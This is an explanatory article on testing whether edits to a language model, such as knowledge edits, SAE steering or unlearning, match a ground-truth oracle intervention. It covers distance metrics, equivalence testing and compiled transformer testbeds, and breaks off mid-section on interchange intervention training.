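# Oracle parity for editing methods: testing whether an edit to a language model matches a known ground-truth intervention

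## Edits, interventions and why a reference is needed

An edit is a deliberate change to a trained language model's weights, or to its activations during a run, meant to alter one chosen behaviour and leave the rest as it was. Engineers may use edits to correct an outdated fact or remove a piece of knowledge without retraining the model. The obvious way to test an edit is to ask the model a question and check whether it gives the wanted answer. A stricter test compares the edited model with an oracle, which is a reference intervention or reference model that is correct because of how it was made. An edit reaches oracle parity when its effects differ from the oracle's by no more than a stated tolerance, on stated inputs and measures.

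### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, lay the calculation out as a grid, with the tokens along one side and the model's layers along the other. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on which token it is and where it stands. Every layer then adds two things to that vector:

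$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which uses units called heads to carry information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT reliably predicts "Seattle".

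The weights are the numbers that determine what each head and each MLP does to its input. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. GPT-2 XL, the main model in that work, has 1.5 billion weights. Activations are the vectors that the model computes anew for each text, at each layer and token position.

An edit can change a model's activations or its weights, and Meng and colleagues did both to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. They first searched for a vector that makes "Paris" the likely continuation when it replaces the output of one MLP at the last token of "Space Needle". This is only an activation edit, so "Seattle" comes back once the output is no longer overwritten. They then changed the MLP's weights with a small algebraic update, called a rank-one edit, so that the MLP produces the new vector itself. The weight edit remains in place for every later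 text, including texts nobody thought to test, which is a large part of why weight edits are hard to judge.

### Ablation, patching and circuits

The crudest activation edit is ablation, in which a researcher overwrites an activation with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and checks what the model can no longer do. Suppose that ablating some component stops a model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The component may have processed information about the landmark, but it may equally have processed information about the sentence being in English or stating a location. Ablation cannot tell us which.

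*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how activation patching can identify which activations affect a model's answer. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation, such as the output of a particular MLP, replaced by the saved one. The experimenter checks how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change, and repeats the test for the other layers. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so any activation that moves the answer towards "Paris" has to do with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead identify activations involved in handling language. The patched output usually falls between the two unpatched outputs.

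The token position at which a patch works depends on the layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a test on OLMo-2-13B, an openly released model, using sentences such as "the linguist will see the student" followed by a passive version with its last word missing. Patching activations from the "linguist" sentence into a run that would otherwise answer "actor" can change the answer to "linguist". The patch works at the subject noun in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

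The replacement value matters too. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) define a component's indirect effect as the change in a chosen measure when an experimenter sets the component to a value it would not otherwise have had. They warn that setting a component to zero, adding noise to it and replacing it with its value from another input are different operations and will single out different components.

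Patching can test whether a model implements a specific algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model first identifies the landmark and then looks up its city. An interchange intervention replaces the activation that supposedly holds the landmark with the same activation from the Louvre prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer exactly as the algorithm would with only the landmark variable changed.

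A circuit is the subset of components and connections said to carry out a task. Heimersheim and Nanda invent one for the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the pair by raising the score of "Prize". Even in this simple circuit, patching results need careful interpretation. When activations from a run on the phrase are patched one at a time into a run on random words, only the neuron restores "Prize", because the copied "Nobel" is not enough without "Peace". Patching corrupted activations into the run on the phrase instead shows that the head, the neuron and both word vectors are all necessary.

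Real circuits are messier. The best-known one is GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some heads detect which name occurs twice and its position, and later heads, called name movers, avoid that name and copy the other. When a name mover is ablated, a previously inactive backup head takes over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The effect of an edit therefore depends on how the rest of the model responds as well as on what the edited component did.

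### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation usually carries several pieces of information at once, and overwriting all of it is a blunt way to change one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to pull the pieces apart. It rewrites an activation $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j, \qquad f_j \ge 0$$

Each dictionary entry $j$ is a latent with a fixed direction $d_j$ and a strength $f_j$ that varies from input to input; $b$ is a constant. Training pushes $\hat{a}$ close to $a$ while penalising the sum of the strengths, so that most of the strengths are zero on any one input.

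An SAE edit changes a latent's strength and rebuilds the activation. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, illustrate this sort of edit with the prompt "My favorite color is", which a model completes with "blue" before the edit and "red" after it. In their SAE experiments, they make the chosen latent dominant by setting it to a multiple of the largest strength present. Their "intervention success rate" measures whether the requested feature appears in the text, and a second score measures whether the text is still coherent. Both are worth measuring, but neither shows whether the edited model's state resembles the one it would be in if the context called for "red".

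### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Suppose a language model has been edited to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edit could have changed the fact, so that the model uses Rome in everything that depends on the tower's location, or it could have changed only the reply to that phrasing, and the completion would be the same either way.

Researchers have known this for years, and they usually respond by testing the edited model on more prompts. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, to tell a real change from what they call "regurgitation". Each false fact comes with paraphrases, for which the answer should change, and prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as other places in Paris in the tower example, for which it should not. When they simply trained one layer of GPT-2 XL on the new statement, the new answer became more probable than the true one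 in 100% of cases. But on the neighbours, the true answer was more probable only 40.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether edited models respond correctly when the wording of a prompt changes. The study applied nine recent editing methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. On ordinary CounterFact prompts ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is"), the edited models gave the new answer 96% to 98% of the time. When the prompt ended in "is not", they still gave it 67% to 77% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the editing method MEMIT, success fell from 93.4% on the plain prompt to 37.3% when the model had to judge whether the edited statement was true or false, which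 is worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits link the subject's name to the target word, largely regardless of the words between them.

That is probably right in outline, though Liu and colleagues overstate it when they write that every method collapses on every dataset. On Wiki-Counterfact, one of their four datasets, the Llama models gave the new answer to "is not" prompts only 4% to 8% of the time. Liu and colleagues also concede that these prompts have no correct answer to score against, and they count the edit target as wrong. The deeper difficulty is that we don't know how a model would complete the sentence if it had learned from ordinary training that Darrieux's mother tongue was English. If an unedited model completes "is not" with "French" half the time, much of the failure comes from the model rather than the edit, and a perfect edit would reproduce it.

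The same problem arises with anything that should follow from the edit. If the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome, it is unclear whether the Champ de Mars, the park beside it, moves too. The rating guide in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) includes a good example of text that is consistent with the edit, which puts the park in Rome near the tower, and a good example of text that is consistent with itself, which leaves both in Paris. The tower could also move to Rome while the park stays in Paris. Consistency rules out some of these combinations but doesn't determine which of the rest is correct.

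Looking inside the model does not settle the matter either. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses the Paris-to-Rome edit as its running example and lists the learned features that appear in the model's computation on the Rome side. Some are about Rome. One responds most strongly to a passage on rival popes in Rome and Avignon. Another promotes Bologna, Padua and Ferrara, and responds most strongly to a passage on Hebrew printing presses in Mantua. The list alone does not show whether those last two features are signs of a sloppy edit or what any model would compute for a landmark in Italy.

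Some damage does not show up in a model's answers to questions about facts. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examines how a model chooses between what is stored in its weights and what a document in its context says. In the clearest case, a model given 1,000 edits had the same score on the general knowledge test MMLU as the unedited model. But on facts that no edit had touched, its error in deciding when to rely on each source was twenty times that of a model given a random disturbance of the same size. Tests of the edited fact, its paraphrases and its neighbours miss this damage because they check the model's answers, not how it arrives at them.

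### Where an oracle comes from

Asking more questions helps test an edit, but someone has to write the expected answers, and beyond the simplest cases those answers are guesses. An oracle lets us compare the edit with a known ground-truth intervention instead. There are three known ways to get an oracle.

One way is to build the mechanism into the model. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. If the program computes $3x$ and then adds 2, setting the intermediate value to 12 must give 14, so an edit meant to set that value can be checked against this output. Compiled models look little like trained ones because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to carry out known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from Tracr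 programs and one was a simplified version of the circuit for identifying indirect objects. The mechanisms in these models are known with high certainty, but each model does only one small task.

In an ordinary model, a patch from a counterfactual run can serve as the oracle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use this method for the task with Mary and John. To change the name the model should produce, their oracle edit replaces the original activation with the one from a second prompt that differs only in that name. An edit that adds and removes a few SAE latents then has to change the model's behaviour in the same way. The patch is a credible reference because the model itself computes the new activation when the name is different. However, it applies only to the chosen location and pair of prompts,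 and it offers no standard for a permanent change to the weights.

The natural oracle for that is a model retrained on different data. This idea is most common in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of some training examples, the forget set, from a trained model. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) defines the oracle model as one that never trained on the forget set. For the tower, the counterpart would be a model trained on a corpus in which the Eiffel Tower had always stood in Rome, and that model's answers about the Champ de Mars would be the correct ones. Retraining a large model for one comparison is very expensive, and repeating the process gives a different model each time. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) therefore uses the term "matched retraining reference" instead of "exact oracle", because each retrained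 model is only one of many that the same procedure could have produced.

"Oracle parity" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term, so searching for it will miss most of the work. Makelov and colleagues write of the "ground-truth edit" and the "ground-truth intervention". Georgiev and colleagues use "oracle matching", mainly for training a model towards the oracle's outputs rather than for grading it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", recommends that researchers name a "reference model", ideally one retrained from scratch. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses the distribution of possible retrained models as its "operational reference distribution". The "activation oracles" in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) are models trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations, which is a different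 sense of "oracle".

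## How parity is defined and measured

The claim that an edit matches its oracle is incomplete until we know five things: the intervention to match, the inputs for the comparison, the quantity to measure, the distance between two values of that quantity, and the tolerance, which is the largest distance that still counts as a match. Write $q(x)$ for the quantity measured on input $x$, $d$ for the distance and $\tau$ for the tolerance. An edit then has parity with its oracle on a set of inputs $X$ when

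$$d\big(q_{\text{edit}}(x),\, q_{\text{oracle}}(x)\big) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

A complete parity claim about the Eiffel Tower might be that, on each of 500 held-out questions about the tower's location, the edited model's next-token probabilities are within 0.05 nats of those of a model retrained on a corpus that puts the tower in Rome.

The theory of causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model fairly describes a complicated one, uses similar components. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines approximate abstraction using a similarity function, a probability distribution over interventions, a summary statistic such as the expected value, and a cutoff. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the worst case instead of an average. A worst-case standard is much harder for an edit to meet, since one bad prompt in 500 is enough to fail it.

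### Stating the intervention and the inputs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should state the class of interventions they have in mind and the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. Even then, the evidence usually narrows the possible explanations to a group, which they call an equivalence class, rather than to one. They illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. If the only test of the tower edit is the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", an edit to the fact and an edit to the reply belong to the same equivalence class. Testing with paraphrases and questions about nearby places can distinguish them.

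Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read more strongly than the evidence supported. The researchers attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable results.

The choice of intervention can change what counts as the ground truth, even in a compiled model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a tiny Tracr model that outputs the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". The model uses one connection only to carry token positions. Setting that connection to zero removes the positions, so the connection looks essential. Replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, because token positions are the same in every input. An earlier study had treated the circuit found by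 zeroing as the truth and used it to grade three search algorithms that rely on replacement. All three appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on individual connections and graded all three against the circuit that replacement implies, all three recovered it perfectly.

The choice of inputs matters for a similar reason. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that the sentence templates they used to study subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, they took a circuit found on one sentence and patched it in another to encourage a plural verb, but the model favoured a singular one. Parity on one template is therefore weak evidence of parity on another. The prompts in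 $X$ should be held out and varied in wording, especially if the edit's training used the oracle's outputs. As Georgiev and colleagues point out, a model fine-tuned on a sample of those outputs may match the oracle only on that sample.

### KL divergence and the recovery score

For next-token probabilities, the usual distance is the KL divergence, which compares two whole distributions. If $P$ is the oracle's distribution and $Q$ the edited model's, then

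$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\, \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

It also depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$. In the order above, the penalty is largest where the edited model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the oracle. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses this order to train models towards an oracle, while Yang and Yeung measure the divergence in the reverse order. A parity claim should therefore state the order.

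Another weakness of KL divergence is that it can become infinite in practice. In theory a language model gives every token some probability, but computers round very small numbers to zero. The divergence is infinite if even one token has zero probability in the second distribution but not in the first. Wu and colleagues ran into this with Pythia-160M, even at 64-bit precision, and left KL divergence out of their main results.

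The recovery score is simpler. It uses one number per model, such as the probability of a target token, and gives the share of the gap between the unedited model and the oracle that the edit has closed:

$$R = \frac{\text{unedited} - \text{edited}}{\text{unedited} - \text{oracle}}$$

Suppose the unedited model gives the target "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and the oracle gives it 0.20. An edit that lowers the probability to 0.25 has a recovery score of $0.65/0.70 = 0.93$. On paraphrases, the unedited model and the oracle still give 0.90 and 0.20, but the edited model gives 0.70, so its recovery score is only $0.20/0.70 = 0.29$. Another edit lowers the probability to 0.05 and scores 1.21. The last column below gives the KL divergence from the oracle, with all tokens other than "Paris" grouped together.

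| Case | Probability of "Paris" | Recovery score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.36 |
| Edit, on paraphrases | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Edit, on the original prompt | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.007 |
| Oracle | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Edit that goes too far | 0.05 | 1.21 | 0.14 |

A recovery score above 1 means the edit overshot parity. The edit in the last row suppressed "Paris" more than the correct intervention would have, and its KL divergence is twenty times that of the edit that scored 0.93. Treating higher recovery scores as better would wrongly rank it above that edit.

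The same problem arises in circuit research. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) score a circuit by a ratio of the same form, with a fully ablated model in place of the unedited one and the full model in place of the oracle. They found that researchers were using the ratio for two purposes, so they split it into two metrics. One rewards high performance, so larger values are better. The other measures the distance from 1 in either direction, so zero is best. The second kind, $|1 - R|$, is the one to use for parity. It is 0.07 for the good edit and 0.21 for the one that overshoots.

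The recovery score follows a single token, so it ignores where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose the unedited model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "Rome" 0.05 and all other tokens 0.05, and the oracle changes these to 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. An edit that produces 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75 gets a perfect recovery score of 1.00, even though it moved probability from "Paris" to the other tokens instead of to "Rome". Its KL divergence from the oracle is 1.90 nats, which is worse than the unedited model's 1.73.

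The score is also unstable when the unedited model and the oracle nearly agree, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the unedited probability is 0.21 and the oracle's is 0.20, an edit that gives 0.25 has a recovery score of −4, though it is just as close to the oracle as the edit that scored 0.93. Wu and colleagues found this effect in real data. For one sentence, the distance of a circuit's score from 1 was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 with a larger circuit. Most of the extreme values came from sentences where the full model's effect was near zero, and the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller for those sentences. Researchers should therefore report the plain difference alongside the ratio.

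### What averages hide

Comparing the edited model's mean with the oracle's can hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose that on two prompts the target's probability is 0.1 and 0.9 under the oracle, but 0.9 and 0.1 under the edited model. Both means are 0.5, even though the edit is off by 0.8 on each prompt. An evaluation should therefore compute the distance on each prompt before averaging, and also report the spread and the worst cases.

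Something like this happened with GPT-2 Small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues found that it didn't match the model on many individual prompts. Scores ranged widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. They warn that when scores vary this much, a circuit may match the model on average partly because very high and very low scores cancel out.

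Average recovery depends on whether one divides before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose one prompt has probabilities of 0.90 unedited, 0.20 under the oracle and 0.25 after the edit, and another has 0.30, 0.20 and 0.30. Recovery, the drop in probability from the edit divided by the drop under the oracle, is 0.93 on the first prompt and zero on the second, for an average of 0.46. Averaging the probabilities first and then dividing gives 0.81. Both figures are valid, but a paper's result is hard to compare with others unless the paper states which method it used.

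Claims about averages and claims about single prompts also need different evidence. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates three kinds of question: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Activation patching over a set of prompts answers the second kind. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about particular cases "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". An oracle provides such supervision because a researcher can run it and the edited model on the same prompt and compare the results. Averaging the results before comparing them loses this advantage.

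### Where the tolerance comes from

Two models retrained by the same procedure will differ a little, and an edit should not have to be closer to either of them than they are to each other. The tolerance for a retrained oracle should therefore come from replication noise. Yang and Yeung first set fixed limits of 0.5 nats on two kinds of damage from unlearning, but the retrained reference itself met the full standard in only one of 45 combinations of model and random seed. So they replaced the fixed limits with ones based on independent retrainings, whose answers on individual facts differed by up to about 0.9 nats in the typical model family.

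A noisier oracle is therefore easier to match. Of the 38 unlearned models that met Yang and Yeung's revised standard, 29 came from the Qwen family, whose retrainings varied most. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest tolerance of any family to every model, only four still passed. A parity result should be reported with its tolerance in plain units, so that readers can see whether the edit was good or the tolerance was wide.

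Replication noise is different from the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of prompts. Adding prompts reduces that uncertainty but doesn't make two retrained models more alike. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which tests on 200 prompts per task variant, estimates how much two scores for the same circuit can differ purely because of which prompts are in the test set. It uses this estimate to judge whether a circuit's shortfall on a new variant is larger than chance would explain.

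An activation patch has almost no replication noise, since the same patch on the same prompts gives the same activations each time. The tolerance has to come from a judgement about how large a difference would matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give an example from physiology. If a rise in acidity of about 0.3 pH units would explain a certain kind of muscle fatigue, a researcher might treat changes within 0.1 units as negligible. Someone testing an edit could similarly base the tolerance on the smallest change in probability that would alter the answers users see. However the tester chooses the tolerance, they should fix it before seeing the results.

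### Testing for equivalence

A significance test that finds no difference between the edit and the oracle does not establish parity within the chosen tolerance. The test only measures evidence against the assumption that there is no difference, and with few prompts or noisy data, that evidence can be weak even when the edit is bad.

The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) turns the burden of proof around. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, traces equivalence testing to pharmacokinetics, where researchers want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. TOST begins by assuming that the difference is too large and asks whether the data rule that out, once in each direction. Let $\bar{\delta}$ be the mean difference between the edited model and the oracle over $n$ prompts, and $s$ the standard deviation of the differences. The two test statistics are

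$$t_L = \frac{\bar{\delta} + \tau}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\bar{\delta} - \tau}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

A large positive $t_L$ rules out a true difference of $-\tau$ or lower, and a large negative $t_U$ rules out one of $+\tau$ or higher. The researcher may claim equivalence only if both tests are significant, usually at the 5% level. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\tau$ and $+\tau$ leads to the same decision.

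Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the mean difference in the target's probability is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.10. With 10 prompts, the data are inconclusive, because $t_U$ is only −0.95, short of the −1.83 required, and the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08. The ordinary test gives $t = 0.63$, far from significant, which a careless tester would take as a match. With 100 prompts and the same mean and standard deviation, the edit matches the oracle within the tolerance, because $t_L$ is 7 and $t_U$ is −3, both well past the required 1.66 in magnitude, and the interval runs from 0.003 to 0.037. The ordinary test gives $t = 2.0$ and just detects a difference, so the same tester would reject the edit even though the difference is too small to matter.

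Strict tolerances require many prompts. According to Lakens's figures, an 80% chance of showing that two identical means are equivalent requires 70 observations per group if the tolerance is half a standard deviation, and 1,713 if it is a tenth. Running both models on the same prompts halves those numbers if the tolerance is set relative to the spread of the paired differences.

Yang and Yeung screened 820 unlearned models for signs that they still held the deleted facts, and 322 passed. But a model can pass such a screen because the test fails to detect facts it still holds. When Yang and Yeung applied TOST with a tolerance of 0.93 nats, only 28% of those 322 tested as equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

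By contrast, the "equivalence" test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) starts by assuming that a circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. A circuit passes if the data do not refute this. Two compiled circuits passed and four circuits from trained models failed. The passes are weaker evidence than the failures because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, they did not study how often the test misses a real difference. The test also counts how often one side wins, but not by how much. In the example with 0.1 and 0.9 swapped, each side wins once, so the edit would look ideal.

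TOST can also miss differences on individual prompts if it is applied to average differences. Swapping predictions between prompts leaves a mean difference of zero, so with enough prompts TOST will find the means equivalent. It is better to test a distance that cannot cancel across prompts, such as the absolute difference or the KL divergence on each prompt. Because these distances are never negative, only the upper of the two tests is needed.

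### Four levels of parity

Parity can be measured in four places, and parity in one does not guarantee parity in the others. The most common is parity of outputs, where the edited model and the oracle give similar probabilities on prompts about the thing edited, including paraphrases. If the oracle is a retrained model, the comparison should ideally cover many retrained models instead of one, which is the idea behind the KLoM metric of Georgiev and colleagues.

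Parity of side effects means that the edited model matches the oracle on unrelated inputs, even where the oracle differs from the unedited model. A model retrained with the tower in Rome may differ slightly on French history too, and the edited model should differ in the same way. An edit can therefore fail by having lower error than the oracle on these inputs. Yang and Yeung found that unlearning methods that simply suppress the deleted facts drove the error on retained facts far below the retrained reference's, and they count that as a distortion. The recovery score works poorly here because the oracle and the unedited model nearly agree on unrelated inputs, so its denominator is close to zero. KL divergence or a plain difference works better.

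Parity of internal states means that the two models compute similar activations at a chosen layer and token position. The length of the difference between the two activation vectors is a poor guide to its effect on the output, though it is the obvious distance to use. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating one SAE latent barely changed that probability. Ablating another raised it to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much. It is more meaningful to apply the same intervention to both states and check whether it has the same effect. With a retrained oracle, even choosing what to compare is difficult, because two training runs may store the same information in different directions.

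The last level is response to further training. A researcher fine-tunes the edited model and the oracle on the same new data and compares how they change. In unlearning, the new data are usually the deleted facts. If the edited model recovers them much faster than a model that never knew them, the edit hid the knowledge instead of removing it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* therefore follows its output matching with relearning tests. Here too, the oracle needs to be trained in the same way and for just as long as the edited model. When Yang and Yeung retaught the deleted facts to a model that still knew them, its outputs on other text drifted, and the drift generally grew with the number of training steps. Without a reference trained for just as long, a tester would have blamed that drift on the edit.

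## Ground truth built into the model

An oracle edit is easiest to defend when researchers decide how the model will work before they build it. They have done this in two ways. They can write a program and turn it into a transformer, so the program determines what an edit to any of its variables should do. Or they can generate activations directly, without a model, as sums of directions they chose.

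### A programming language for transformers

The usual language for such programs is RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) to allow only the operations that a transformer's layers can carry out. A RASP program works on sequences that are all as long as the input, starting with the tokens and their positions, counted from zero.

The program builds new sequences from old ones. An elementwise operation acts on each position separately, as an MLP does, so tripling the position indices of "hello" gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. Two operations, "select" and "aggregate", move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as holding the same token. "Aggregate" then averages the values at the marked positions. If the values are 10, 20 and 30,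 and each position selects itself and everything before it, the averages are 10, 15 and 20. "Selector width" counts the marked positions instead of averaging their values. With the condition "same token", it turns "hello" into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, because the letter l occurs twice.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues still wrote short RASP programs that sort, make histograms and check that brackets balance. They did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody can write one by hand in any programming language, and the same limit applies to every testbed built on RASP.

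### Compiling a program into weights

Weiss and colleagues could work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but they relied on training to find the weights. In one test, they trained a small transformer on a counting task and penalised both wrong answers and attention patterns that differed from the program's. It reached 99.9% accuracy. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, did away with the training. Their compiler calculates the weights from the program in six steps:

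1. It traces the program into a graph that runs from the tokens and positions to the output.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
3. It turns each operation into a block. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and each pair of select and aggregate becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every variable is ready before another block needs it.
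5. It gives each variable its own directions in the activation vector, at right angles to those of all other variables, and reserves them throughout the network.
6. It converts the result into the weight matrices of a standard transformer, though one without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models include.

The main example in *Tracr* is the program from the previous section that computes what share of the tokens so far are "x". The model's activations have 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds a marker for whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer. On the input "x a c x", an MLP writes the markers 1, 0, 0, 1, and an attention head averages them to give 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Someone who wants to edit the marker knows exactly which number to change and that no other variable uses that dimension.

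### Deriving an oracle edit

Suppose a program has one variable, $n$, that counts the x's in the input, and it outputs whether $n \ge 2$. On "x x y", $n$ is 2 and the output is true. On "x y y", $n$ is 1 and the output is false. The oracle edit runs the program on "x y y" but sets $n$ to 2, its value on "x x y". The output depends only on $n$, so it must change from false to true. This is an interchange intervention, with "x y y" as the base input and "x x y" as the source.

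The compiled model computes the count in two stages. An attention head divides its attention equally between the x's and a special token that begins every input, then outputs the special token's share. With $n$ x's, this share is $1/(1+n)$, so it is 1/2 for "x y y" and 1/3 for "x x y". An MLP then recovers the count by dividing one by the share and subtracting one. If the model stores counts as categories, as Tracr's sorting program does, each possible count has its own dimension. The oracle edit turns off the dimension for 1 and turns on the one for 2.

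A single flipped answer is weak evidence that another edit matches this oracle, because an edit that always forces the output to "true" would pass the same test. There are eight three-letter strings of x's and y's, which make 64 pairs of base and source. Four of the eight strings contain at least two x's, so the edit that forces "true" agrees with the oracle on exactly 32 pairs. Pairs on which the oracle leaves the answer unchanged are also useful. If the base is "x x y" and the source is "x x x", $n$ rises from 2 to 3 and the answer should stay true.

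Agreement on all 64 pairs would not distinguish an edit to $n$ from an edit that copies the source's final answer. To tell them apart, the program needs a second output that depends on $n$, such as whether $n$ is even. With "x y y" as the base and "x x y" as the source, the oracle edit changes both outputs to true, whereas copying the first answer leaves the second output false. The program determines how every variable that depends on $n$ should change, whereas in the Eiffel Tower example it was unclear what else should change along with the tower's location.

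A program could in principle supply an oracle for weight edits as well. To test an edit meant to raise the threshold permanently, a researcher would change the comparison to "$n \ge 3$", recompile the program and compare the edited model with the recompiled one on every input.

### Where compiled models fall short

Compiled models have a tidy structure that makes them good oracles but also makes them easy to edit. Each variable has its own axis, so an editing method could succeed on these models by changing one coordinate at a time and then fail wherever variables share dimensions. Compiled models also produce definite answers, while language models raise and lower the probabilities of many tokens at once. Lindner and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat success on compiled models as "a minimum bar".

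They also tried to make the models more realistic by compressing their activations into fewer dimensions. For the program that computes the share of x's, training reduced 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance. More worryingly, a compressed model of a sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original stored each token's target position as a category, with one dimension per position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. An oracle edit that switches between the original dimensions would no longer make sense. Training for correct answers, with a penalty for departing from the original's layer outputs, did not preserve the mechanism.

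### Training a network to follow a program

To keep the mechanism in place during training, we need to define what it means for a network to implement a program. *Causal Abstraction* gives a definition based on an alignment, which assigns each variable in the program a group of the network's activations and a rule for translating them into the variable's value. Activations that correspond to no variable go into a leftover group. The program is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the program.

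Interchange interventions make this testable because they set activations only to values that some real input produces. In the counting model, setting the attention head's output to 0.4 would imply a count of 1.5, for which the program defines no output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the program and the network give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary accuracy.

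Interchange intervention training (IIT) turns this test into a training objective. Write $P_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the program's output on base input $b$ when variable $V$ has its value from source input $s$, and $M_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the transformer's output when the components aligned with $V$ have their activations from $s$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(P_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; M_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

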